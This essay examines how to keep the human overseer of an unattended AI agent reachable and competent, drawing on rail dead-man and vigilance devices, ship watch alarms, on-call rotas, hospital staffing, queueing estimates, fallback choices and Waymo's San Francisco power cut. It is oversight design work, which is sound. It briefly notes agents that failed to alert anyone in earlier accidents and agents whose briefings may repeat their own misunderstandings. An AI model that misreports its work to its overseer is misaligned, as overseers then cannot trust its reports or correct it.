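In February 2024 a train driver for the mining company BHP filled in a fatigue questionnaire before a week of night shifts in Western Australia. The answers indicated a low risk. On the fourth night the driver ran an iron ore train into the back of another, possibly during a microsleep, a few seconds of sleep that a person may not notice. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Low-speed collision between trains M05519A and M05519B* (2024), the driver had slept badly all week but reported feeling wide awake.

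Railways have checked on drivers during the journey for decades. Most later devices were designed to correct a failing of earlier ones, although every type is still in use somewhere.

### The pedal that the driver holds down

The oldest design is the dead-man control, a pedal or handle that the driver has to keep pressed. If the driver collapses and lets go, the brakes come on. On the Croydon trams in south London, a warning sounds for 4 seconds before the brakes come on, so a driver who has only shifted position can press again. The design can fail because an unconscious driver may keep the control pressed.

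That is probably what happened near Waterfall, south of Sydney, on 31 January 2003, when a passenger train overturned on a curve, killing the driver and six passengers. The NSW Ministry of Transport's official investigation report, *Waterfall*, found it highly probable that the driver had become incapacitated, possibly by a heart condition, with the train at full power. The driver weighed about 118 kg, and tests with volunteers showed that the legs of a person over 110 kg were heavy enough to hold the pedal down. Pressing the pedal into position took at least 84 newtons, but it stayed there until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons. An instructor had warned the railway about the problem in 1988.

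The train overturned about 70 seconds after the driver applied full power. The investigators concluded that a timed device, of a kind already fitted to some other trains in the state, could have braked the train in time. They also warned that a train can get into danger faster than the shortest timed cycle, so a timer can't fully replace the pedal. The train also had a guard with an emergency brake, but nobody had trained the guard to recognise a runaway train.

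The Croydon accident suggests that a driver doesn't have to be heavy to keep a dead-man control pressed after losing awareness. On 9 November 2016 a tram entered a 20 km/h curve at 73 km/h and overturned, killing seven of its 69 passengers. *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* (2017), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, concluded that the driver had probably lost awareness during 49 seconds in which the tram needed almost no control. A microsleep was possible but could not be established. The handle worked when investigators tested it, so the driver must have kept pressing it throughout. The weight of an arm can be enough to hold it down. The tramway has since specified a holding force of 5.5 to 8.5 newtons, the weight of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 kg.

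### The pedal that the driver must also release

French railways introduced another design in 1965, after drivers had used a strap to defeat a control they were meant to hold. The driver must regularly press and release the new control, so a dead weight on it soon sets off the alarm. *Questions raised on the design of the "dead-man" device installed on trams* (Foot and Doniol-Shaw, 2008) gives typical limits for trams of 12 seconds for holding the control down and 2 seconds for leaving it released. A buzzer sounds if the driver exceeds either limit, and the emergency brake comes on 2 seconds later. The limits on mainline trains are 55 seconds and 5 seconds.

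Operating a dead-man control is hard work. A tram driver who uses the full time allowed between presses pushes the button about 257 times per hour of driving. In Paris, drivers developed disorders of the hands, wrists, arms and shoulders, which Foot and Doniol-Shaw link to the shape of the control handle. The designers had copied the handle from the Lyon metro, where an automatic pilot did most of the driving, so people rarely needed it.

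Operating the device also doesn't prove that a driver is alert, because people can keep up a rhythm while half asleep. Foot and Doniol-Shaw cite experiments by Mollard and colleagues (1991) that compared drivers' use of the pedal with their alertness. As drivers became less alert, they released the pedal more often and for longer, but they kept operating it during the same periods in which they failed to respond to speed limits and stop signals. Something similar probably happened in Rouen in August 2004, when a tram ran into another at a stop. The driver, who was probably drowsy, had operated the device at least twice without seeing the tram ahead.

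Saint-Étienne kept a simpler arrangement. Its tram drivers hold a pedal halfway down, and the emergency brake comes on at once if they release it or push it further. The weight of an incapacitated driver's leg would therefore stop the tram instead of keeping it going. Drivers there had no complaints about the pedal, and Foot and Doniol-Shaw consider it the safest of the French designs because it reacts fastest. However, the evidence for any of these designs is thin. None of the operators the two researchers met could recall a case in which a dead-man device had made a difference to safety.

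### The warning that the driver must answer

Many locomotives use a timer instead. Every minute or so, a light or bell comes on and the driver has to press a button. This is much less tiring than pressing a pedal every few seconds, but it leaves a longer gap between checks.

The best-documented failure is the collision at Beresfield, north of Sydney, on 23 October 1997, when a loaded coal train ran into the back of another that was waiting at a signal. The inquiry report, the NSW Department of Transport's *Coal Train Collision*, describes a device that stayed quiet for 60 seconds and then flashed a light. A bell followed after 17 seconds, and the brakes came on 17 seconds after that. Either the driver or the second crew member could reset it. The locomotive's recorder shows how little this helped:

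| Time | Event | Seconds before the collision |
|---|---|---|
| 6:30:15 | The train passes a caution signal | 130 |
| 6:30:54 | The crew press the button | 91 |
| 6:31:20 | The crew press the button again | 65 |
| 6:31:46 | The train passes a stop signal | 39 |
| 6:32:02 | The driver applies the emergency brakes | 23 |
| 6:32:25 | The train hits the one ahead at 50 km/h | 0 |

Haworth, Regan and Larsson (2000) wrote in *The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives* that the crew acknowledged the device up to the point where a collision was inevitable. The recorded times differ slightly from that account and are more troubling, because the crew still had plenty of room to stop when they last acknowledged the device. Even 26 seconds later, at the stop signal, the train was 678 metres from the one ahead and needed about 579 metres to stop.

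The two presses were only 26 seconds apart, so a light can't have prompted the second. The inquiry thought the driver was probably in a state of fatigue in which people can perform simple, familiar tasks but can't react quickly to anything critical. Haworth and colleagues likewise concluded that a crew could operate the device almost automatically.

Even if the device had measured attention perfectly, it would have acted too late to prevent the collision. If both men had fallen into a deep sleep just after the last press, the light would have come on 5 seconds before the collision, and the brakes would have come on 29 seconds after it.

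BHP's train in 2024 had a similar device, which showed lights after 70 seconds, sounded a tone after 75 and applied the emergency brakes after 90. As the train moved slowly forward, the driver silenced the tone four times, when the train ahead was 543, 472, 304 and 47 metres away. The last press came 14 seconds before the impact, and the driver did not remember any of the four. Nobody was hurt, because the train was moving at only 12 km/h.

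A shorter cycle does not solve this problem. In a 2019 freight collision that ATSB (2024) attributed to fatigue, the light was set to come on after 40 seconds and the alarm 10 seconds later. A shorter cycle does detect a collapsed driver sooner, which matters at high speed. Mok (2024), in *System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway*, puts the usual limit on British mainline trains at 60 seconds, plus 5 seconds to respond. A train at 125 mph covers about 3.6 km in those 65 seconds. But a shorter cycle also makes drivers press the button more often, and the more often people press a button, the less likely they are to think about it.

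The Beresfield inquiry suggested a different remedy, a device that recognises caution and stop signals and requires the driver to acknowledge each one, so the check would come when attention mattered most. The inquiry also proposed varying the required response at random, which would also guard against deliberate cheating.

### The camera that watches for sleep

After the accident, Croydon fitted its trams with Guardian, a camera system that detects when a driver's eyes close. It then sounds an alarm, vibrates the seat and alerts the tram operator's staff. TfL, London's transport authority, preferred it to a conventional vigilance device because it monitors the driver constantly and prompts them only when needed. An alert driver has nothing to press, so pressing can't become a habit.

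The Guardian camera can't stop the tram, and Stewart (2020) explains why in *RAIB Report*, a letter from the British rail regulator. Guardian had no formal safety rating, so nobody could have certified it as part of the braking system. In city streets, the camera can also misclassify a driver who is carefully watching something to one side as inattentive, so automatic braking would have caused stops that could themselves injure people.

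Guardian recorded 382 fatigue events in the 11 months from April 2018 and 167 in the 10 months from April 2019, so the monthly rate fell by about 52%. These are the operator's own counts of alarms, not accidents, and the operator redesigned the drivers' shifts between the two periods. The camera may have helped mostly by showing which shifts were exhausting drivers. Guardian's manufacturer, Seeing Machines, reports in its case study *Croydon Tramlink Advancing Safety, Wellbeing and Operational Excellence with Guardian* (2026) that Croydon has kept the system and recently upgraded it.

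At 13 of the most dangerous places on Croydon's tram network, a beacon triggers the brakes if a tram exceeds the speed limit by more than 5 km/h or 10%, whichever is greater, even if the driver is not alert. On a 20 km/h curve, the brakes apply above 25 km/h, while the tram in the accident would have stayed upright at up to 49 km/h. Software could similarly cap how many records an agent can delete, whether or not the overseer is paying attention.

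A camera is less suitable for an agent's overseer. Few people would accept one in their home all night, and an overseer asleep beside a loud phone may still be reachable. Most checks on overseers will probably still require a person to answer a question, with the weaknesses that the railways found.

### The ship's watch alarm

A ship's officer may spend hours alone on the bridge at night while an autopilot steers, which is closer to an overseer's situation than driving a train. The bridge navigational watch alarm checks that the officer is still awake. Under the standard that the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, adopted in 2002, the captain sets a quiet period of between 3 and 12 minutes. When it ends, a light flashes on the bridge. If the officer does not press a button, the alarm spreads in stages:

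- after 15 seconds, it sounds on the bridge;
- after another 15 seconds, it sounds in the quarters of the captain or a backup officer;
- after another 90 seconds, it sounds where other crew members can hear it, though large ships may allow up to 3 minutes for this step.

The alarm calls somebody else to take over rather than stopping the ship, which makes sense for a vessel that needs a long distance to stop and may be in a busy shipping lane. At 12 knots, a ship travels about 1.3 km before the captain's alarm sounds if the quiet period is 3 minutes, and about 4.6 km if it is 12 minutes. The longer setting may be fine in mid-ocean but could be far too long near rocks.

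The alarm also works only if it is switched on. In February 2015 the cargo ship *Lysblink Seaways* ran aground at full speed in western Scotland while the only officer on watch was inattentive after drinking. Nobody had switched on the watch alarm. It was also off on the *Danio*, which ran onto the Farne Islands in March 2013 while its lone watchkeeper was asleep. International rules require the alarm to be on whenever a ship is under way at sea, and the 2002 standard restricts its settings to the captain, but neither prevented these groundings. For an agent, the software that holds the passwords should run the check and withhold them if someone has turned the check off.

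### How often to check on an agent's overseer

A sleeping train driver is dangerous at once because the train needs constant attention, while an agent can work safely for hours with an unreachable overseer if it makes no serious mistake. Checks during the run are therefore most useful when the overseer might suddenly have to step in.

In the worst case, the overseer becomes unreachable just after answering a check, and the agent makes a damaging mistake at the same moment. If nothing else raises an alarm, nobody learns of the problem until the next check goes unanswered. The software can still prevent lasting damage if

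checking interval + response deadline + time to halt < harm time.

In a ten-hour run of the billing job, from 11 p.m. to 9 a.m., the harm time for wrongly deleted invoices is still 60 minutes, and the colleague still has 20 minutes to answer a check. The software then needs 5 minutes to halt the agent and postpone the nightly job that overwrites the last backup. The interval between checks must therefore be less than 35 minutes. A 30-minute interval gives a worst case of 55 minutes, 5 minutes less than the harm time.

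But the colleague does not need to answer every 30 minutes all night, because the agent can do lasting damage only while it is changing live data:

| Part of the run | Work | Harm time | Checks after the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 p.m. to 3 a.m. | Converts a copy of the database | None, since the agent can make a new copy | None |
| 3 a.m. to 5 a.m. | Changes the live database | 60 minutes | 3:00, 3:30, 4:00 and 4:30 |
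| 5 a.m. to 9 a.m. | Compares the results, with permission only to read | None | None |

A fixed two-hour interval would also produce four checks, at 1, 3, 5 and 7 a.m., but only the 3 a.m. check would fall within the dangerous work. The worst case would be 145 minutes, more than twice the harm time. A fixed 30-minute interval would be safe, but it would interrupt the colleague 19 times, and by the tenth check they might be answering as automatically as the crew at Beresfield.

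If the colleague misses the 3 a.m. check, the agent can keep working on the copy while the software calls somebody else, as a ship's alarm does. But if the company can't reverse the 4 a.m. switch of customers to the new database, the agent needs approval beforehand, because the next check would come too late, however short the interval. The software can request that approval in the 3:30 check.

The weak point of this calculation is the harm time, which the company has to estimate before it knows what the agent will do wrong. It should use the shortest plausible figure.

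A quick reply also doesn't mean that the colleague has noticed anything. Four taps on "OK" between 3:00 and 4:30 would be no better than the four presses at Port Hedland. A better check would list what the agent has changed since the last check and ask how many invoices each database now holds. The colleague would have to look at both numbers to answer, and a difference between them would signal a problem. The software could also adopt the Beresfield inquiry's idea and send an extra check before the agent starts on each new table.

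The time a reply takes may also be informative. About an hour before the Port Hedland collision, the driver answered one warning while only the light was showing, but after that answered every warning only once the tone had started. A colleague who replies within a minute at 3:00 and takes 18 minutes at 3:30 has met the deadline both times, but may be struggling to stay awake. They may also have been making coffee, so a slow reply is a reason to phone them, not to halt the agent.

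## How quickly and how well the overseer must respond: on-call practice

An overseer who answers a check at 3:30 a.m. still has to deal with whatever the agent reports next. Software companies and hospitals both depend on people who are on call at night. Software companies have published more about how to organise this, but hospitals have better evidence on whether responding faster helps.

### On-call work in software companies

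Online services break at night, so the companies that run them keep an engineer on call. When monitoring software detects a serious fault, it sends the engineer a page, an urgent alert to a phone. Google's *Being On-Call*, a chapter of its book on running large services, gives typical response times of 5 minutes for services that the public uses and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. Great Circle's *How often should your engineers be on call* (2018) explains that response time is measured until the engineer is logged in and working on the problem, so acknowledging the page on the phone isn't enough.

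Google relates these times to how long a service may be down. A service that must work 99.99% of the time has an allowance of about 13 minutes per quarter:

0.0001 × 90 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes ≈ 13 minutes.

An engineer who took 30 minutes to respond to a single fault would use up more than two quarters' downtime allowance. At 99.999% availability, the allowance is only about 80 seconds a quarter. Google's *On-Call*, a chapter of a later book, suggests that such systems may need to repair themselves.

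The response time also determines what a person can do while on call. With a 5-minute target, Google's engineers need a charged laptop within arm's reach and can't travel. With 30 minutes, they can run an errand or make a short commute. Great Circle also lists dinner or a film, provided the engineer brings a laptop and is ready to leave. The billing agent's 20-minute deadline would let the colleague cook dinner but not go for a long drive.

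The note-taking company Evernote, which contributed to Google's second chapter, sorts events into those that require paging the engineer at once, those that can wait until the next working day, and those it only records. An agent's messages need similar sorting. Claude Code most often stops to offer a choice between approaches, which would rarely justify waking anyone.

Many Google teams have a primary and a secondary engineer on call, and in some the secondary takes the pages that the primary misses. Paging software typically waits a few minutes for the primary to acknowledge a page before calling the secondary. If the wait is 5 minutes, the secondary has 15 minutes left to meet the billing agent's 20-minute deadline. For planned absences, *Rules for a healthy on-call rotation*, a guide for engineers, makes the primary responsible for arranging cover in advance.

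Some of these practices confirm that a person is available, but others only assume it:

| Practice | What it confirms | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Rota | Who is responsible tonight | That this person is reachable |
| Handover email at the end of a shift | That the last engineer described the open problems | That the next engineer has read it |
| Acknowledgement of a page | That somebody has received it | That they can fix the fault |
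| Call to the secondary | That the primary did not answer in time | That the secondary will |
| Login to the faulty system | That the engineer has working access | That they understand the fault |

The confirmation therefore comes only after something has gone wrong. A start check would make it happen earlier. The simplest version is a test page at the start of each shift, which the engineer must answer by logging in from the laptop they would use in an emergency.

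### Specialists on call in hospitals

The best evidence on whether an expert has to be on site comes from a year-long trial in a Philadelphia intensive care unit. In *A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit*, Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned each week to one of two arrangements. In some weeks, an intensivist, a senior doctor who specialises in intensive care, worked in the unit from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. In the other weeks, the daytime intensivists went home and were available by telephone. Three residents, doctors still in training, staffed the unit every night of the trial.

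The trial covered 352 nights and 1,598 patients. Of those admitted when an intensivist was there at night, 19% died in the unit, compared with 18% of the others. Length of stay did not differ significantly either. The researchers also found no benefit for the sickest patients, for patients who arrived at night, or in the months when the residents had the least experience. The plausible effects on deaths ranged from a 10% reduction to a 28% increase, so the trial could have missed a small benefit.

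This is encouraging for a rule that requires only a reachable overseer, but the patients also had three doctors in the building. Those doctors had to discuss every new admission and critical event with an intensivist or a fellow (a more senior trainee) within an hour, whether or not they thought they needed advice. The intensivists at home received a median of two calls a night. An unattended agent has no resident beside it. The nearest equivalent is the agent itself, which did not call in the accidents described earlier. A list of compulsory alerts, like the one for the billing job, would bring the agent's supervision closer to the arrangement in Philadelphia.

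Other studies of intensive care mostly agree with the trial. *Comparing mortality among adult, general intensive care units in England* found no association between the type of night cover and deaths. *Nighttime intensivist staffing and the timing of death among ICU decedents* covers 27 American units with strong daytime staffing. It gives an odds ratio for death of 1.08 with night intensivists, where 1 means no difference, but the plausible range is wide, from 0.63 to 1.84. Night cover by video may also work. *The Case for Telemedicine-Enhanced Nighttime Staffing in a Neuro-ICU* reports that 6.3% of patients died with remote specialists and 9.7% with specialists on site, although the remote group stayed longer and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

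Kerlin and colleagues cite an exception, a study of 22 units where intensivists did not routinely treat patients during the day. The units with an intensivist at night had lower mortality. Night cover may matter most where there is little expert supervision the rest of the time, and many unattended agents work under those conditions.

Trauma centres, which treat severe injuries, depend more on physical presence because surgeons must operate in person. *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022), from the American College of Surgeons, requires the surgeon to be at the bedside within 15 minutes of the most serious patients' arrival at larger centres, and within 30 minutes at smaller ones. Each centre must meet its limit at least 80% of the time and report its results. Trainees may begin treatment, but their presence doesn't satisfy the requirement. State rules published by the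 Wisconsin Legislature similarly require smaller centres to show from medical records that they meet the 30-minute limit in 80% of cases. The college's 2026 edition takes effect in October 2027.

These rules check a centre's record over many patients, whereas a start check confirms that one person is available on one night. Agents need both, because an overseer who passes every start check may still respond slowly to an alert. However, the 80% threshold would be too low for some agent work. Emergency doctors can treat a patient until the surgeon arrives, but if an agent is about to do something irreversible, nobody is there to limit the damage in the one case in five when the overseer responds late.

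It is harder to establish whether the rules save lives. *The conference effect* (Jenkins, Painter and colleagues, 2019) compared 12,256 patients admitted during four annual surgery conferences, when many surgeons were away, with 82,399 admitted in the weeks before and after. Mortality did not change at centres verified by the American College of Surgeons, but at unverified centres the odds of death were 1.2 times as high during conferences. Among patients at unverified centres with stab wounds, gunshot wounds and similar injuries, mortality rose from 11.6% to 15.9%. Conferences for cancer specialists and health researchers had no such effect, which makes a coincidence less likely.

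Jenkins and colleagues credit the college's staffing requirements but had no data on which surgeons were absent or how long patients waited. The increase also came entirely from centres that their own states had verified at the highest level, so official verification did not always protect patients. The study does suggest a weakness in naming a secondary. If two people each miss one page in ten for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same page only once in a hundred. The second person adds much less if both are at the same conference or on the same failed phone network.

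The University Medical Center in Utrecht always has one trauma surgeon in the hospital and a second on call, available within 20 minutes. In *Outcome of severely injured patients in a unique trauma system*, van Wessem, Leenen and colleagues (2023) followed 313 patients who needed urgent surgery and intensive care. They judged that only one of the 59 deaths might have been preventable, and results were no worse outside office hours. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers work at the hospital. They describe the wider evidence that on-site surgeons reduce mortality as mixed, although a recent review linked having one on site to fewer deaths among severely injured patients.

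An overseer of software can do almost everything remotely, so the intensive care results are the closer guide. But trauma care shows that those results stop applying when harm would occur before the doctor could reach the bedside or, for an agent's overseer, the laptop.

### From the alert to a useful decision

An overseer who acknowledges an alert may not be able to help for some time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks measure two times separately when an agent hands a problem to a person: the time to acknowledgement, which ends when the person confirms the alert, and the time to competent control, which ends when they are able to take over properly. It also proposes recording what information the person received and what the agent did while it waited. The paper is a working draft and reports no results, but the distinction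 is useful because companies can easily meet a target for acknowledgement alone.

In the billing example, the overseer has 40 minutes between the alarm at 3:20 a.m. and the loss of the last backup at 4:00. The table compares the colleague, who is awake, with the developer, who is asleep. The times are invented.

| Part of the response | Colleague, awake | Developer, asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing and acknowledging the alert | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
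| Waking fully, reaching a laptop and logging in | 1 minute | 9 minutes |
| Understanding what the agent has done | 14 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Restoring the invoices | 8 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total | 25 minutes | 45 minutes |

Both people would meet a 5-minute acknowledgement target. The colleague has competent control after 17 minutes and finishes at 3:45. The developer needs 35 minutes to gain control and finishes at 4:05, five minutes after the backup has gone.

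A developer woken by an alert is slower at every step because people who wake suddenly think more slowly and make worse decisions for a while, an effect known as sleep inertia. It is usually strongest in the first few minutes and mostly fades within half an hour, though it can last longer after deep sleep or several short nights. A 20-minute deadline can therefore require a decision while the person's judgement is still impaired. Google avoids night shifts where it can by splitting a team between distant time zones, so that each site covers its own daytime.

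An overseer who is awake can still judge badly. Google warns that stress pushes engineers towards quick, habitual reactions. If an outside system has caused the same page three times in a week, the engineer is tempted to blame that system the fourth time without looking. An overseer who has seen three harmless alerts about invoice formats could likewise dismiss one that matters.

An overseer who is busy with something else also needs time to remember what the agent was doing and what they last told it, which usually gets harder the longer they've been away. For this reason, Google's engineers typically do no project work during an on-call shift, and Evernote frees its on-call staff from project work too. An overseer who is writing their own program may acknowledge an alert within seconds but still be thinking about that program.

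The overseer can save time by halting the agent before trying to understand the fault. In its guidelines for a new team, Google likewise told engineers to reduce the effect on users before dealing with the cause. If the developer had acknowledged the alert and then immediately run a command to halt the agent and postpone the nightly job, the 4:00 deadline would no longer have applied. Somebody has to prepare that command in advance, because an abrupt halt halfway through a database change can also cause damage.

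### What makes an overseer competent

A competent overseer knows the task, has the authority to stop it, and has enough current information to decide. The start check covers the first two, but whether the overseer has enough information changes throughout the run.

Google's training suggests how much on-call engineers need to know. Most of its teams don't expect new engineers to be ready until they have been there for three to nine months. When Google formed a new team in California, its members worked through a checklist of about two dozen skills, such as reversing a faulty update and blocking unwanted traffic, and practiced by acting out recent faults. After two months, the more experienced members began to shadow the outgoing team's shifts, and at three months they took over with the old team as backup.

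An overseer for one night's billing migration needs much less than this, and the Claude Code data suggested that a working grasp of the task is enough. The overseer should at least have halted such an agent and restored a table from a backup before, and needs to keep in practice. Google wants each engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter, because people who rarely deal with a system become overconfident or underconfident and discover gaps in their knowledge only during an emergency. This will be a particular problem with reliable agents, because the overseer of an agent that raises one alert a year may never have handled a real alert.

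Authority means that the colleague can halt the migration without asking anyone, even if the halt turns out to be unnecessary. If the colleague must first reach a manager, the manager's response time counts as well. But the colleague may need help with repairs from the company that hosts the database, so the start check should also provide that company's emergency number.

The agent can supply much of the current information. According to LeadDev's *Orchestrate a team of agents to reduce on-call burden* (2026), the real bottleneck in responding to night pages is the work of piecing together scattered data. Google reduces that work with playbooks, which explain how serious each alert is and what to try first. An agent could keep a similar briefing up to date throughout the run, so that it is ready before anything goes wrong. For the invoices, it might contain:

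- the problem in one sentence, such as "412 invoices do not fit the new format";
- every change to live data since the last check, with the command that reverses it;
- the next irreversible event and its time, here the loss of the backup at 4:00;
- the available choices, and what the agent will do if nobody replies;
- the colleague's earlier decisions during the run.

Such a briefing could cut the colleague's 14 minutes of reading to perhaps 5. But an agent that has misunderstood its task will probably repeat the misunderstanding in its briefing. The software should therefore take countable facts, such as the number of invoices in each database, directly from the databases and show them beside the agent's account.

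A company can test whether its overseers use this information. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally giving reviewers a proposal that is wrong but harmless, and having software block the action if they approve it. The share of errors that reviewers catch measures their competence better than a job title or a fast reply does.

### How many agents one person can oversee

Even a competent person becomes unavailable if too many agents need them. Google allows at most two incidents per 12-hour shift, because finding the cause, repairing the damage and writing a report takes six hours on average. It also limits on-call duty to 25% of an engineer's time. With two people on call in week-long shifts, a team at one site therefore needs at least eight engineers. Google warns that frequent minor alerts make people pay less attention to serious ones.

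Questions from agents are usually smaller than incidents, but there may be many more of them. Suppose that each agent asks a question once every two hours on average and that the overseer needs 6 minutes to deal with it. Ten agents send 60 questions in a 12-hour shift, which take up 6 hours, half of the overseer's time. That sounds manageable, but some questions arrive while the overseer is busy with another and have to wait. A standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from question to answer, including the wait:

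mean time to answer = handling time / (1 − utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of the overseer's time that the questions take up. For ten agents, the mean is 6 / (1 − 0.5) = 12 minutes. For 18 agents, utilisation is 90% and the mean is 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 minutes. The same model shows how many answers would miss the billing agent's 20-minute deadline:

| Agents | Utilisation | Mean time to answer | Answers later than 20 minutes |
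|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 7 minutes | 5% |
| 5 | 25% | 8 minutes | 8% |
| 10 | 50% | 12 minutes | 19% |
| 15 | 75% | 24 minutes | 43% |
| 18 | 90% | 60 minutes | 72% |
| 20 | 100% | Keeps growing | Nearly all, eventually |

The formula assumes that one person answers questions one at a time, in order of arrival, and does nothing else. It also assumes that questions arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most take little time to answer but a few take much longer, and that the queue has had time to settle. If every question took exactly 6 minutes, the mean time to an answer with 18 agents would be 33 minutes instead of 60. Bursts of questions would make it longer.

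The result also depends on what agents do while they wait. The formula applies to agents that carry on with other work and keep asking questions at the same rate. If each agent instead stops until it gets its answer, it adds no more questions to the queue in the meantime. The mean for 18 agents then falls to about 19 minutes, but each agent is idle about 13% of the time.

When the overseer is busy, small changes in handling time have a large effect on response time. If recalling the context adds one minute to each question, the mean response time for 15 agents rises from 24 minutes to 56. With 18 agents and that extra minute, each hour's questions would take 63 minutes to handle, so the overseer would never catch up. If a good briefing cut handling time from 6 minutes to 5, the mean for 18 agents would fall from 60 minutes to 20.

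A second overseer helps even more. Two people who share the questions from 18 agents would answer in about 7.5 minutes on average, because a question waits only when both are busy. However, each would have to understand all 18 tasks. If they split the agents evenly, each would need to understand only nine tasks, but the average response time would rise to about 11 minutes.

The start check for the billing job should therefore count the agents that already depend on the colleague. A colleague who already oversees 15 agents could answer a test message within a minute during a quiet spell at 11 p.m., but adding the billing agent as the sixteenth would raise the average response time for all of them from 24 minutes to 30.

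## What happens when the overseer cannot be reached

Some alerts will go unanswered however good the rota is, so a rule about availability must also specify what the agent does when no one responds. Stopping can be unsafe, even though it looks cautious. A car that stops automatically in its lane is safe only if the traffic behind it can stop too, and an agent can halt at an equally bad point in its work.

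### Five fallbacks for an agent

The right fallback depends on the state in which the agent would leave its work:

| Fallback | A task it suits | A task it would harm |
|---|---|---|
| Halt at once | Emailing new prices to 5,000 customers, when the prices may be wrong | Converting a live table of invoices |
| Finish the current step, then halt | Converting a live table of invoices | Emailing customers, if the whole mailing counts as one step |
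| Undo | Updating a website, when the new version causes errors and the old one worked | Restoring a billing database to a 3:00 backup at 3:40, which erases the payments made in between |
| Continue with reversible work only | Summarising 3,000 contracts, when one of them raises a question | Repairing a program in circles, as in the overnight Codex run that wasted $700 |
| Hand over to a second person | Controlling the cooling in a vaccine store, which can't wait until morning | A job that only one person understands |

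Suppose the agent is converting the amounts on 10,000 live invoices from dollars to cents, and has done 6,000 when an alert goes unanswered. A $40 invoice now reads 4,000 if the agent has converted it and 40 if it hasn't. If the agent halts, a billing program that expects dollars will charge some customers $4,000, and one that expects cents will charge others 40 cents. Finishing might take two more minutes and would put every amount in cents, so a program that expects cents could read them all correctly. But if the alert is about the conversion, finishing would spread the error, and the agent should undo the work instead.

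Databases offer some protection. They can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, so an instant halt partway through does no damage. But engineers often split a large conversion into batches, because one huge transaction can lock customers out of the table until it ends.

A company can also combine fallbacks. For example, the billing agent can work on the copy while the software calls somebody else. The company should choose the fallback for each stage before the run, because an agent in trouble may judge poorly how to get out of it, and nobody is there to check its reasoning.

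Halting loses less work if the agent can resume where it stopped. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, a guide for developers, recommends saving a checkpoint before resource-intensive work and resuming from the last one after an interruption. The platform doesn't replay lost steps automatically, so the developer has to decide how each task should recover. Saved work may also be out of date. For chats interrupted for more than a few minutes, Cloudflare suggests that the software might keep the partial answer but not continue it. An overseer who replies at 8 a.m. to a question from 3 a.m. should likewise see the current state of the database before approving anything.

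### Drones that lose their pilot

Drone operators have to choose the fallback before take-off, because once the radio link fails they can't send the drone a new plan. The drone monitors the link throughout the flight and begins its lost-link procedure if no signal arrives for a set time, often a few seconds. A typical small drone hovers briefly in case the signal returns, climbs to a preset height, flies back to its take-off point and lands. A larger one may follow a planned route to a landing site, and the operator gives air traffic controllers that route in advance.

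A drone can follow its return plan correctly and still crash. If it returns at a height of 30 metres, it could hit a 40-metre crane in its path, and if it was launched from a moving boat, it may return to open water. It also needs enough battery to get back. An agent that may have to undo its work must also reserve enough time to do so. If restoring a table takes 10 minutes and the last backup is deleted at 4:00, the agent must begin by 3:50.

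Part 107, the US rule that covers most commercial flights by small drones, already requires the pilot to make sure before each flight that the control links work. It also requires the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver.

The FAA's proposed Part 108, published in August 2025, would allow routine drone flights beyond the pilot's line of sight under general rules. Until it takes effect, operators still need individual permission for most such flights. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the final version had been under federal review since 10 July and was due by 7 December. It also mentions a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, which found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.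 Those gaps matter most when a drone is flying home without a pilot.

### The San Francisco power cut

A working link is not enough if the people at the other end are too busy to reply. Waymo's self-driving taxis can send a question to a remote assistant in ambiguous situations. The car waits for the answer, which the assistant gives without taking control of the car.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but a surge in these requests created a backlog.

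Waymo (2026) described the sequence of events in a filing to the state's utilities regulator. The city's emergency services gave their account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic signals go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation that caused the power cut and find a Waymo car blocking traffic | SFMTA |
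| About 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5:00 | Requests to remote assistants rise well above normal | Waymo |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
| 5:32 | A fire call comes in, and a Waymo car later blocks one of the crews; a dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo at 5:53 | SFMTA |
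| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars | SFMTA |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Many cars must have stopped more than once, and some stops were ordinary delays in heavy traffic, so several accounts were wrong to report almost 1,600 stranded cars. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest by hand, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

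The city's count is much lower but probably misses many incidents, since SFMTA noted that staff had put emergencies ahead of paperwork. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved a blocked bus or tram. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved themselves, while the city had records of at least four such incidents.

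Emergency dispatchers could not reach Waymo either. They called its hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company directly, which had also been necessary during an emergency in June 2025.

Waymo (2026) said in a separate statement that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one assistant for every 43 cars, which is enough on an ordinary day because few cars need help at once. If staffing was similar in December and a tenth of the 829 cars had asked for help at the same moment, about 70 assistants would have had 83 requests while also serving other cities.

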